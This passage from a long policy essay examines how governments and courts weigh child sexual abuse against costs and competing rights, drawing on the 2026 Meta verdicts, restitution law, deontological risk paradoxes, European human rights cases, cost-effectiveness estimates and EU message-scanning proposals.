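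Because of these costs, the International Center for Law & Economics wants early dismissal of lawsuits against platforms that meet certified standards. But it also argues that no speech is infinitely valuable, so some loss of lawful speech may be worth accepting to prevent serious harm. A policy cannot treat both a child's safety and free speech as infinitely valuable when they conflict. A rule that targets contact between adults and children, or known abuse images, would threaten much less lawful speech than a general duty to prevent harm.

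### The two verdicts of March 2026

Leary's 2026 testimony drew on two jury verdicts from March of that year. The verdicts show how far liability has begun to shift the cost, although only one concerned sexual exploitation.

| | New Mexico | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Meta | Meta and YouTube |
| Who sued | The state | A 20-year-old woman |
| Finding | Meta misled the public about safety and took unfair advantage of children | Negligence was a substantial factor in harming her mental health |
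| Jury's sum | $375 million | $3 million in damages and $3 million to punish |

MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026) reported that a New Mexico jury penalised Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for misrepresenting its platforms' safety and exposing young users to sexual exploitation and mental health harm. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million, bringing the total to $942 million. The judge also told Meta to improve its age checks and do more to prevent child sexual exploitation, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal and that it works hard to keep people safe.

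The Los Angeles case was about addictive design. *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (ABC News, 2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, the judge refused a new trial in June, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July. In August a federal appeals court let about 2,400 similar lawsuits proceed without deciding whether Section 230 protects the companies, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026). The appeals could still reverse much of this.

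Leary doubts that such sums will change how the companies behave. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so it takes in $375 million in less than a day. Even the full $942 million is less than 2% of its 2025 profit of about $60 billion, and its share price barely moved. Leary wants Congress to set safety rules in advance, because a lawsuit comes after the harm and reaches only a few victims. The New Mexico judge's orders to change the platforms may therefore matter more than the money.

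The money also does not go directly to the abused children. The judge reserved $420 million for treatment services for young people and the rest for prevention, screening and other costs, and state lawmakers will decide how to distribute the money. A penalty deters equally well whoever receives it, but the recipient matters greatly to a victim who needs to replace lost earnings.

Penalties are also a poor guide to how bad the harm was. In October 2026, PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported the outcome of a separate case about deceiving users over privacy. The $25 billion fine is more than 26 times the total in the child safety case, but that doesn't mean the deception was 26 times as harmful. The $375 million in the child safety case came from a formula in a 1970 consumer protection law, which was not designed to measure harm to children.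 Still, $25 billion is about 40% of Meta's annual profit, and any board would find it hard to treat a penalty of that size as a routine expense.

### Compensating victims of abuse images

Deciding who should pay is especially hard when thousands of people share images of one child's abuse. Ost argues in *A New Paradigm of Reparation for Victims of Child Pornography* that victims suffer a continuing harm because they know that someone could be looking at the images at any time. Each person who downloads an image contributes to that knowledge, but the victim would suffer almost as much if any one of them had not downloaded it. A court that asked whether a particular downloader made the difference might therefore find that none of them owed anything.

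The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Paroline v. United States* in 2014. A woman known as Amy had lost about $3.4 million in income and counselling costs, and she asked the courts to make Doyle Paroline, who had possessed two images of her, pay the full amount. The Supreme Court refused by five votes to four. It held that he owed her more than a token sum, reflecting his relative role in causing her losses. Under one dissenting opinion, the law as written entitled her to nothing from him, and under another, he owed the full amount.

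The majority's answer is fair to Paroline, but it left Amy to collect small sums from very many offenders. Congress responded in 2018 with the Amy, Vicky, and Andy Act, which sets minimum restitution of $3,000 for each defendant convicted of trafficking in such images, a category that includes possession. At that rate, more than 1,100 convicted offenders would have to pay before Amy recovered her $3.4 million in losses. Victims can instead take a single payment of $35,000, adjusted for inflation, from a reserve funded mainly by charges on offenders. The payment spares them from pursuing case after case, but it is only about 1% of Amy's losses.

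If each offender owed the full amount, victims could collect it from the richest offender, who would then have to seek shares from the others. Offenders would bear the risk that others could not pay, which the victim bears under the present rule. A serious objection is that someone who possessed two images might end up paying for the acts of thousands. But someone has to bear the shortfall under any rule, and the victim has the strongest claim to be spared it.

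Money can pay for therapy and replace lost wages, but it cannot take the images out of circulation. In a Canadian survey that Humeston cites, 67% of survivors said that the distribution of their images affected them differently from the physical abuse, because the distribution never ends. Ost thinks payment also has symbolic value when it comes from those responsible, since paying acknowledges that they wronged the victim. A court can recognise that wrong even if the victim never knew about a particular download and so suffered no extra distress from it.

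### When an institution protects its mission

Victims can also suffer so that an institution can continue its good works. A blog post in the *Ideological Abuse Series* argues that religious and other close-knit communities often cover up child sexual abuse because they believe their mission is too important to damage. A church may protect an abusive preacher, for example, because he brings people to God. The post claims that almost all such communities do this, which goes beyond the examples it gives, but the motive it describes is easy to recognise.

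The author belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The author knew of no cases of child sexual abuse in the movement, but worries that members who judge actions by their results might protect an abuser whose work seems irreplaceable.

A unit cost could strengthen the temptation to stay silent about abuse. Suppose a charity's directors expect a scandal to cost £5 million in donations, and they value each case of abuse at the Home Office's average of about £89,000. By their arithmetic, silence is the better choice unless the abuser would go on to harm at least 57 more children.

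The calculation is wrong even if one accepts cost-benefit reasoning. Donors who leave may give their £5 million to another charity, so the organisation's loss may not be a loss to society. The directors have also ignored the damage if the cover-up is exposed later, and the lesson other abusers would draw from their silence. Above all, they have a conflict of interest, because they keep their jobs and reputations if nobody finds out.

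Correcting the figures won't reliably prevent a cover-up, because directors who want to stay silent can always assign the mission a larger value. The post recommends committing firmly in advance never to cover up abuse, even if a cover-up seems right at the time. Someone who cares only about results has good reason to accept that advice, because people calculate badly under this kind of pressure.

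### Weighting costs by who bears them

Analysts can respond to unfair distribution by giving some people's losses more weight. British officials are permitted to base these weights on income, and the 2023 revision of the American guidance allowed agencies to do something similar. Since that revision was withdrawn, agencies have gone back to the 2003 approach of describing separately who gains and who loses.

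Income weights fit abuse badly because they give less weight to the same harm when a child's family is better off, even though the abuse is no less serious. In the messaging example, the children's £45 million of losses would equal the company's £60 million of costs if officials multiplied the losses by 1.33. The British formula gives a weight of about 1.34 to people on 80% of the median income. Under this formula, the age checks would pass the cost-benefit test if the children's families had that income, but fail if they had the median income.

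A more suitable weight would depend on how badly off each person would be after the decision. An abused child would be far worse off than a shareholder who receives a slightly smaller dividend or a customer who pays a few pence more. Nobody has an exact figure, but officials can work backwards, as in break-even analysis. They would ask whether a pound's worth of harm to an abused child should count for at least a third more than a pound lost by the company. Most people would probably say yes, in which case the checks should go ahead.

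Officials who use such weights must avoid double counting. If they have already raised the £45,000 to reflect how grave abuse is, a further weight for gravity would overstate the total. They should also publish the unweighted result, so that readers can see how much the weights change it.

Weights can change a decision, but they do not compensate anyone. If officials chose a weight of 1.2, the age checks would still fail the cost-benefit test, and the 1,000 children would receive nothing unless the law made the company liable to them.

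## Do rights forbid the trade, and how can a budget then be set?

When children's losses are given extra weight, it takes a larger saving to justify leaving them unprotected, but a large enough saving still justifies it. Many people reject this reasoning because they believe a child's right not to be abused rules out the trade however much others would gain, just as a judge may not jail an innocent person to please a crowd. A government that agrees with them still has to decide how many specialist police officers to pay for.

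### Constraints, thresholds and strict priority

Philosophers call a rule against doing something, even for the sake of good results, a constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* associates absolute constraints, which have no exceptions, with Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Other philosophers find that too rigid and argue that a constraint holds only until breaking it would prevent a great enough disaster. This threshold can be the same for every wrong or rise with the gravity of the wrong, so that it takes a far larger disaster to justify stepping on a baby than on a snail.

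Giving abuse strict priority over financial loss means holding that one case of abuse matters more than any amount of money lost. Unlike a constraint, which governs what a person does, strict priority ranks outcomes, so it also covers harm that other people would do.

| Choice | Absolute constraint against abuse | Constraint with a threshold | Strict priority for preventing abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
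| Take part in abusing one child to stop others abusing two | Forbidden | Forbidden unless the disaster is large enough | Could be required |
| Leave children unprotected to save each taxpayer £1 | Not covered | Not covered | Forbidden |
| Leave some children unprotected to protect more children | Not covered | Not covered | Allowed |

Critics find the top row paradoxical and ask why, if abuse is so terrible, one act of it is forbidden even when it would prevent two others. Defenders of constraints reply that each person is responsible for their own conduct, so nobody may wrong one child to stop someone else from wronging others. Few people would want officials to reason differently about abuse. But most budget decisions fall under the other two rows, and a constraint against committing abuse does not settle them.

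### When abuse is only a possibility

Almost no decision about children is certain to lead to abuse, or certain not to. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who believes in absolute constraints or strict priority has to say how likely the wrong must be before it outranks every lesser gain. He considers three answers:

- any chance at all
- complete certainty
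- a chance above some limit

If avoiding any chance of abuse outranks every other benefit, nobody may run a children's football team, because vetting never reduces the chance of a dangerous coach to zero. Schools and foster care also carry some risk. Leaving a child with violent parents does too, so a ban on all risk could forbid every option a social worker has.

Requiring certainty has the opposite fault. Officials are never certain that a placement will lead to abuse, so the rule would never apply. They could then place a child with a carer who was 99% likely to be an abuser if it saved enough money.

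Calling abuse infinitely bad doesn't help. As Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, an infinite harm multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite. A foster placement with a 1 in 10 risk of abuse would then be as bad as one with a 1 in 10,000 risk.

Officials can avoid that result by keeping two scores, one for abuse and one for everything else, and using the second only to break ties on the first. They would then choose the safer placement, and they would keep fostering and schools wherever these made children safer overall. But a football club with a 1 in 100,000 risk of abuse would score −0.00001 on the first score, against 0 for an afternoon in a safe home, so officials would have to choose the home however much exercise or friendship the club offered.

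Huemer shows that a limit on risk, though it seems more sensible, leads to a paradox. Suppose a council may not make any decision with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to abuse. Two youth clubs apply for grants, each of which would do a great deal of good but carries a risk of 0.8 in 1,000. The council may fund either club, whether or not it funds the other. But it may not fund both, because the chance that at least one grant leads to abuse is 1 − 0.9992², or about 1.6 in 1,000.

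It would be strange if two grants were each permissible but forbidden in combination, or if their permissibility depended on whether the council signed one document or two.

### Replies to the paradox

The council could apply its limit to all its decisions together. Huemer replies that this would forbid almost any large criminal justice system, since a country that holds millions of trials is nearly certain to punish some innocent people. It would also rule out a country's youth clubs. If there are 10,000 clubs and each carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of abuse, the chance of abuse in at least one is about 9.5%, or 95 times the limit.

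Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch proposed applying the limit to each possible victim instead. If the two youth clubs serve different children, no child faces a risk above 1 in 1,000, and the council may fund both. This proposal is an improvement because it depends on what the council can justify to each child. But it fails if the same child attends both clubs, and Huemer points out that it ignores how many people are at risk. It would forbid a plan that exposed one child to a risk of 1.1 in 1,000 but allow one that exposed a million children to a risk of 0.9 in 1,000, although about 900 of them would probably suffer abuse.

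The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes another reply, which caps the value of lesser goods. Suppose all the world's fun and money could never count for more than 100 points, while one case of abuse counts for minus 10 million. No gain in fun or money could then justify certain abuse, but a large enough gain could justify a risk of up to 1 in 100,000. The entry's objection is that a cap makes little sense for saving lives, because saving a third person matters no less after two others are safe. That objection is much weaker for money, since an extra pound does less for someone already rich. The difficulty is that somebody has to choose the 10 million, and the acceptable risks depend on that number.

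Chad Lee-Stronach defends strict priority in *Moral priorities under risk*. He also suggests that people may sometimes ignore very small risks, such as the chance of killing someone on a short drive to buy a friend painkillers, and Smith develops this suggestion.

Smith also shows how ignoring small risks can go wrong. Suppose people may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million, and one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned. Someone may then give a friend a pill from the pile for a headache. If ten pills are poisoned, the risk of death is 1 in a million and should count. But someone who lists each poisoned pill as a separate outcome has ten risks of 1 in 10 million and may ignore them all. Smith proposes ignoring outcomes because they would be abnormal, not merely because they are improbable.

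Small risks also add up. A parent can reasonably ignore a 1 in 50,000 risk of abuse when choosing a club, but across 10 million children the same risk amounts to about 200 cases, which the minister responsible for them cannot reasonably ignore.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He does not use a limit. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, also denies that people who believe in constraints should judge a risky act by multiplying the wrong by its probability.

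Hansson's rule seems the most useful of these replies for public decisions. It permits a well-run football league, because the children who face its small risks also enjoy the football, but not an institution that exposes 2,000 children to a high risk to save taxpayers £1 each. However, "fair" is vague, and the rule gives little help in deciding how much a league should spend on vetting its coaches.

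Huemer would drop the claim that some wrongs have infinite weight. If avoiding abuse that was certain to happen were worth £10 million, avoiding a 1 in 1,000 chance of it would be worth £10,000. This removes the paradox and still lets rights count for a great deal, but a large enough sum could then justify abuse, which people who believe in absolute rights deny.

### The two dials

Constraints can create problems even when there is no risk. In Huemer's *A Paradox for Weak Deontology* (2009), Mary, a prison employee, finds that others are unjustly torturing two prisoners with machines. She can't stop the machines, but she can turn two dials that change how much pain each prisoner feels.

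| Mary's action | Prisoner A's pain | Prisoner B's pain |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the first dial | Up 1 | Down 2 |
| Turns the second dial | Down 2 | Up 1 |
| Turns both | Down 1 | Down 1 |

Each turn of a dial hurts one prisoner to help the other, which most people who believe in constraints consider wrong. Yet turning both dials leaves both prisoners better off, and it would be cruel of Mary to refuse. Huemer concludes that the constraint is mistaken. One possible objection is that Mary should judge the two turns as a single plan, but Huemer replies that helping B first doesn't weaken B's right not to suffer more pain.

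The economist Bryan Caplan asked Huemer how, if a prisoner refuses the change, Mary differs from someone who vaccinates an unwilling patient for the patient's own good. Huemer answers in Econlib's *Knowledge Reality and Value Book Club Huemer's Last Word Part 2* that nobody needs a victim's consent to stop harming them.

The example supports judging linked decisions together, but it does not support trading abuse for money. Both prisoners end up in less pain, whereas a child whom officials leave unprotected to save money gets nothing in return.

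### The duty not to abuse and the duty to protect

Most people who think abuse is absolutely wrong would still let children play football, even though a coach might abuse them, because they distinguish abusing a child from failing to stop someone else from doing so. A council that funds a properly vetted club has not abused anyone, even if a coach there later does. The duty not to abuse children can be absolute because anyone can fully obey it without making anyone else worse off. But a government could spend its entire budget on preventing abuse and still not prevent all of it, so its duty to prevent abuse by others has to depend on what it can afford.

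Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone has a right to be helped. European human rights law takes a middle course. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and Article 4 prohibits slavery and forced labour. A government cannot justify breaching either article by citing benefits to other people.

The duty to protect people from each other is more limited. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher had become obsessed with a pupil and killed the pupil's father. The European Court of Human Rights held that the police must take reasonable steps to protect someone when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to that person's life, but that this duty must not place "an impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities. The court has since applied the same limit to Article 3 and, in the trafficking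 case *Rantsev v Cyprus and Russia* (2010), to Article 4.

States must still act despite the limit. In *O'Keeffe v Ireland* (2014), the court found that Ireland had breached Article 3 because it had no effective system for protecting primary school pupils from abuse in 1973, when a teacher abused Louise O'Keeffe. She did not have to prove that better safeguards would certainly have prevented the abuse.

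Deciding whether a burden is "disproportionate" still means weighing it against the harm it would prevent. But a government cannot leave children without basic protection just because a cost-benefit analysis came out negative. Above that minimum, judges give ministers wide discretion. The state has a stronger duty to children it has placed in care and to people it has locked up, because they can't leave and depend on it for their safety.

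### When every option wrongs someone

In *The Costs of Tragedy* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum separates the "obvious question" of what to do from the "tragic question" of whether any available option is free from serious wrongdoing. A minister can choose correctly between funding child protection and funding road repairs and still have to face the tragic question. Nussbaum thinks it is worth asking because it helps people design a society in which such choices arise less often.

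A government does not commit a wrong every time it fails to prevent a harm. If ministers have spent a reasonable budget well, a child who suffers abuse anyway has been wronged by the abuser, and perhaps by nobody else. The case is different if the government promised to protect that child, or if money is short only because ministers preferred a popular tax cut.

Where the government has wronged the child, it still has obligations even if it made the best available choice. It may owe the child an honest explanation, treatment, compensation, and a serious effort to avoid facing the same choice next year. A positive net benefit can hide these obligations, because the calculation requires nothing further once the total is above zero.

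### Comparing the cost of each case prevented

Officials can compare programmes to prevent abuse without pricing the abuse itself by dividing each programme's cost by the number of cases it would prevent. This is consistent with the idea that no sum equals the harm, and funding the programmes with the lowest cost per case protects the most children for the money. However, the cases are hard to count.

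*Estimating the cost-effectiveness of an intervention to reduce child sexual abuse (CSA)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much can go wrong in such an estimate. Its author was considering offering online training to help teachers, doctors and others get children to disclose abuse. The post divides the Home Office's £89,000 per victim by an assumed three years of abuse to get £29,667 a year, then assumes that each extra disclosure would end the abuse a year early. At £100 per person, the training seemed to return about 44 times its cost.

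The author invited criticism, and one commenter reworked the figures.

| Step | Original estimate | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Children each trained adult meets in a year | 30 | 30 |
| Share of them suffering abuse that year | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
| Rise in the chance that a victim tells the adult | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Extra disclosures per trained adult | 0.15 | 0.06 |
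| Value of each disclosure | £29,667 | about £19,800 |
| **Benefit per trained adult** | **£4,450** | **about £1,190** |
| **Training cost per extra disclosure** | **£667** | **£1,667** |

The original 1 in 20 was the share of children who suffer abuse at some point in childhood. If abuse lasts three years out of fifteen, only a fifth of those victims suffer it in any one year. The commenter also thought 1 in 20 was too low because it came from children whose childhood was not yet over. They thought a survey of young adults supported about 1 in 10. The value per disclosure fell because the £89,000 includes police and safeguarding costs, which a disclosure would tend to increase.

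On the corrected figures, the benefits of the training still appear to be well above its cost, but this depends on the assumption that it makes children more likely to disclose abuse. Nobody had measured whether training of this kind does so, and the author admitted that this was perhaps the hardest assumption to justify. If the chance of disclosure rose by one percentage point instead of ten, the benefit would be about £119 per trained adult, barely more than the £100 cost, and each extra disclosure would cost about £16,700. The commenter who reworked the figures added that disclosure cannot prevent the first incident and does not always stop the abuse. A trial measuring the training's effect on disclosure would therefore be more useful than a more accurate monetary value for abuse.

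### Varying the value of suffering

An analyst who does need a price can test a wide range of values to see whether the decision changes. Donato, Shanahan and Higgins (1999), in *A cost-benefit analysis of child sex-offender treatment programs*, did this for South Australian prisons. Treatment cost about $10,000 per prisoner. They assumed each reoffence by a released prisoner would harm one child, cost services and the family $19,890, and lead to a prison term costing $137,400. They valued the child's suffering at four levels, from zero to ten times the $19,890.

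The table shows how far reoffending would have to fall for treatment to pay for itself. The last column excludes savings on prison.

| Value of the child's suffering | Total cost of a reoffence | Fall needed | Fall needed without prison savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $157,290 | 6.4 points | 50 points |
| $19,650 | $176,940 | 5.7 points | 25 points |
| $99,450 | $256,740 | 3.9 points | 8.4 points |
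| $198,900 | $356,190 | 2.8 points | 4.6 points |

In a New Zealand programme that Donato and colleagues cite, 8% of treated men reoffended, compared with 21% of a control group. A fall of 13 percentage points would justify the treatment at any of the four values, even if the child's suffering were given no monetary value. On this evidence, a minister could fund treatment without choosing a monetary value for abuse.

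That result depends heavily on prison costs, which are the largest item at every value except the highest. Without them, a 13-point fall is enough only at the two higher values. The prison savings are real, but they arise only if the police would have caught the man. Preventing the crimes of a man who would have escaped detection may spare several children without saving the state anything on prison.

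The $19,650 is also less reliable than its precision suggests. No one had asked the public what it would pay to prevent child sexual abuse, so Donato and colleagues adapted values from New Zealand surveys about road injuries. They valued permanent emotional damage at $177,200, but assumed that only about 6% of victims suffer it and that 38% suffer little or no damage. They handled this weak evidence well by trying a wide range of values.

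### Listing what has no price

Some effects are hard to price even within a wide range. An analyst can list them beside the priced ones, in words or in their own units. The minister with £20 million might see a table like this.

| Use of £20 million | Cases of abuse prevented | Deaths prevented | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist police and trained school staff | 100 | 0 | Current victims get help sooner |
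| Public awareness campaign | 60 | 0 | None known |
| Safer road junctions | 0 | 8 | Fewer serious injuries |

The minister can reject the awareness campaign at once, because the police and school programme does better on every measure. The table rightly leaves open the choice between that programme and the road junctions, because no calculation has settled it.

But a list of unpriced effects is easy to ignore. The US Department of Justice listed dignity among the benefits of its prison standards without explaining how dignity affected its choice of standards. A rule requiring ministers to say which unpriced effect changed their decision, or why none did, could prevent this.

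### Scoring investigations without money

When somebody other than the victim tells the police about abuse that happened years ago, an investigation might stop a man who is still abusing children, but it might also traumatise a victim who never asked for it. Hannah Maslen, a philosopher, and Colin Paine, a police officer, designed the Oxford CSA Framework to help officers decide whether to investigate. *Weighing Ethical Considerations in Proposed Non-Recent Child Sexual Abuse Investigations* (Hughes and Jonas, 2020) describes how the framework's points work.

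| Consideration | Points |
|---|---|
| Justice and deterring other offenders | +2 to +4, depending on how solvable the case is |
| Threat from the suspect | 0 if dead or serving a long sentence, +2 if low, +3 if medium |
| Harm to the victim from an investigation | −1 to −3 |
| Demands on police resources | 0 to −2 |
| Public confidence in the police | A small adjustment either way |

Officers investigate if the total is positive. If the suspect poses a high threat, they investigate without calculating a total, much as they would under a rule of strict priority.

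Hughes and Jonas welcome the framework but think its weights lack a clear justification. If the suspect is free and poses even a low threat, the points in favour of investigating come to at least 4, so the greatest harm to the victim, at −3, cannot stop an investigation unless another consideration, such as a shortage of officers, also counts against it. They also call it dangerously mistaken to go straight to an investigation when the threat is high, because Maslen and Paine themselves say that officers must weigh a high threat against a risk that the victim will be suicidal.

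The points for resources also seem too low. Maslen and Paine cite data suggesting that an old case can take up to 268 times as many officer hours to investigate as a recent one, yet the extra work can subtract only 2 points. Hughes and Jonas suggest dividing the value of an investigation by its cost, which would be close to comparing the cost of each case prevented.

The framework uses points instead of money, but it still puts everything on a single scale. One point of harm to a victim cancels one point of deterrence, and somebody had to decide that these were equal. The framework therefore does not answer the objection that such things have no common measure.

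Hughes and Jonas want a panel of people with lived and professional experience of child sexual abuse to help set the weights. Survivors know things about the effects of an unexpected call from the police that a philosopher or a detective may not. They will sometimes disagree, and a panel cannot prove that −3 is the right number, but it would make the choice of weights fairer. Officers should still ask about each victim's wishes, approach the victim cautiously and be ready to stop.

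### Scanning private messages

The choice is harder still when protecting children may violate other people's rights. Technology companies can find known abuse images by checking the pictures users send against a database of digital fingerprints. Software can also try to recognise new images, or messages in which an adult is grooming a child, but it makes more mistakes than when it matches known images. On services with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so a company would have to scan it on the user's device.

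In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let courts or independent authorities order companies to look for known and new images of child sexual abuse, and for grooming. Supporters argued that abusers would otherwise move to services where nobody could detect them. Opponents objected to searching the messages of people not suspected of a crime, and warned that any way around encryption would also help criminals and oppressive governments.

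Privacy is at stake on both sides, because a survivor whose images strangers are sharing has lost privacy too. The European Court of Human Rights has given each side some support. In *K.U. v Finland* (2008), someone had placed a sexual advertisement in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law prevented the police from finding out who had done so. The court held that Finland had failed to protect the boy and that confidentiality must sometimes give way. But in *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), it ruled that Russia could not require a messaging service to weaken encryption for all its users.

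These rulings are consistent. Governments may limit the right to a private life where that is necessary and proportionate. The right not to suffer inhuman treatment is absolute, but a government's duty to protect people from such treatment by private individuals has limits. Neither right automatically overrides the other, so whether they permit a particular kind of scanning depends largely on how well it works and how many innocent people it affects.

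Suppose users of a service send a billion pictures a day, of which 1,000 show abuse. Software that guessed whether new pictures showed abuse, catching 90% of those that did and wrongly flagging 1 in 100,000 of the rest, would flag 900 abuse images and about 10,000 innocent ones. Software that matched pictures against known abuse images would make about one mistake a day if it wrongly flagged only one picture in a billion. The case for matching is therefore much stronger, although matching can't help a child whose abuse images aren't in any database.

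The Commission's impact assessment put a monetary value on the costs to companies and public authorities and on the savings to society if there were less abuse, but it described the effects on privacy and other rights only in words. It thus left unpriced a harm that regulation might cause, whereas the US Environmental Protection Agency, when it stopped pricing health, left unpriced a harm that regulation would prevent. A positive net benefit in euros therefore cannot show that scanning is justified, because it leaves out the effects on rights, which are the main objection to scanning. Pricing privacy would not settle the matter either, since people who object to mass searches on principle are not asking for compensation.

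EU lawmakers moved away from compulsory scanning. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to limit detection orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the national governments agreed on a version that would drop compulsory scanning and permanently allow companies to scan voluntarily. Companies had been relying on a temporary exception to EU privacy rules, which lawmakers passed in 2021 and later extended to 3 April 2026.
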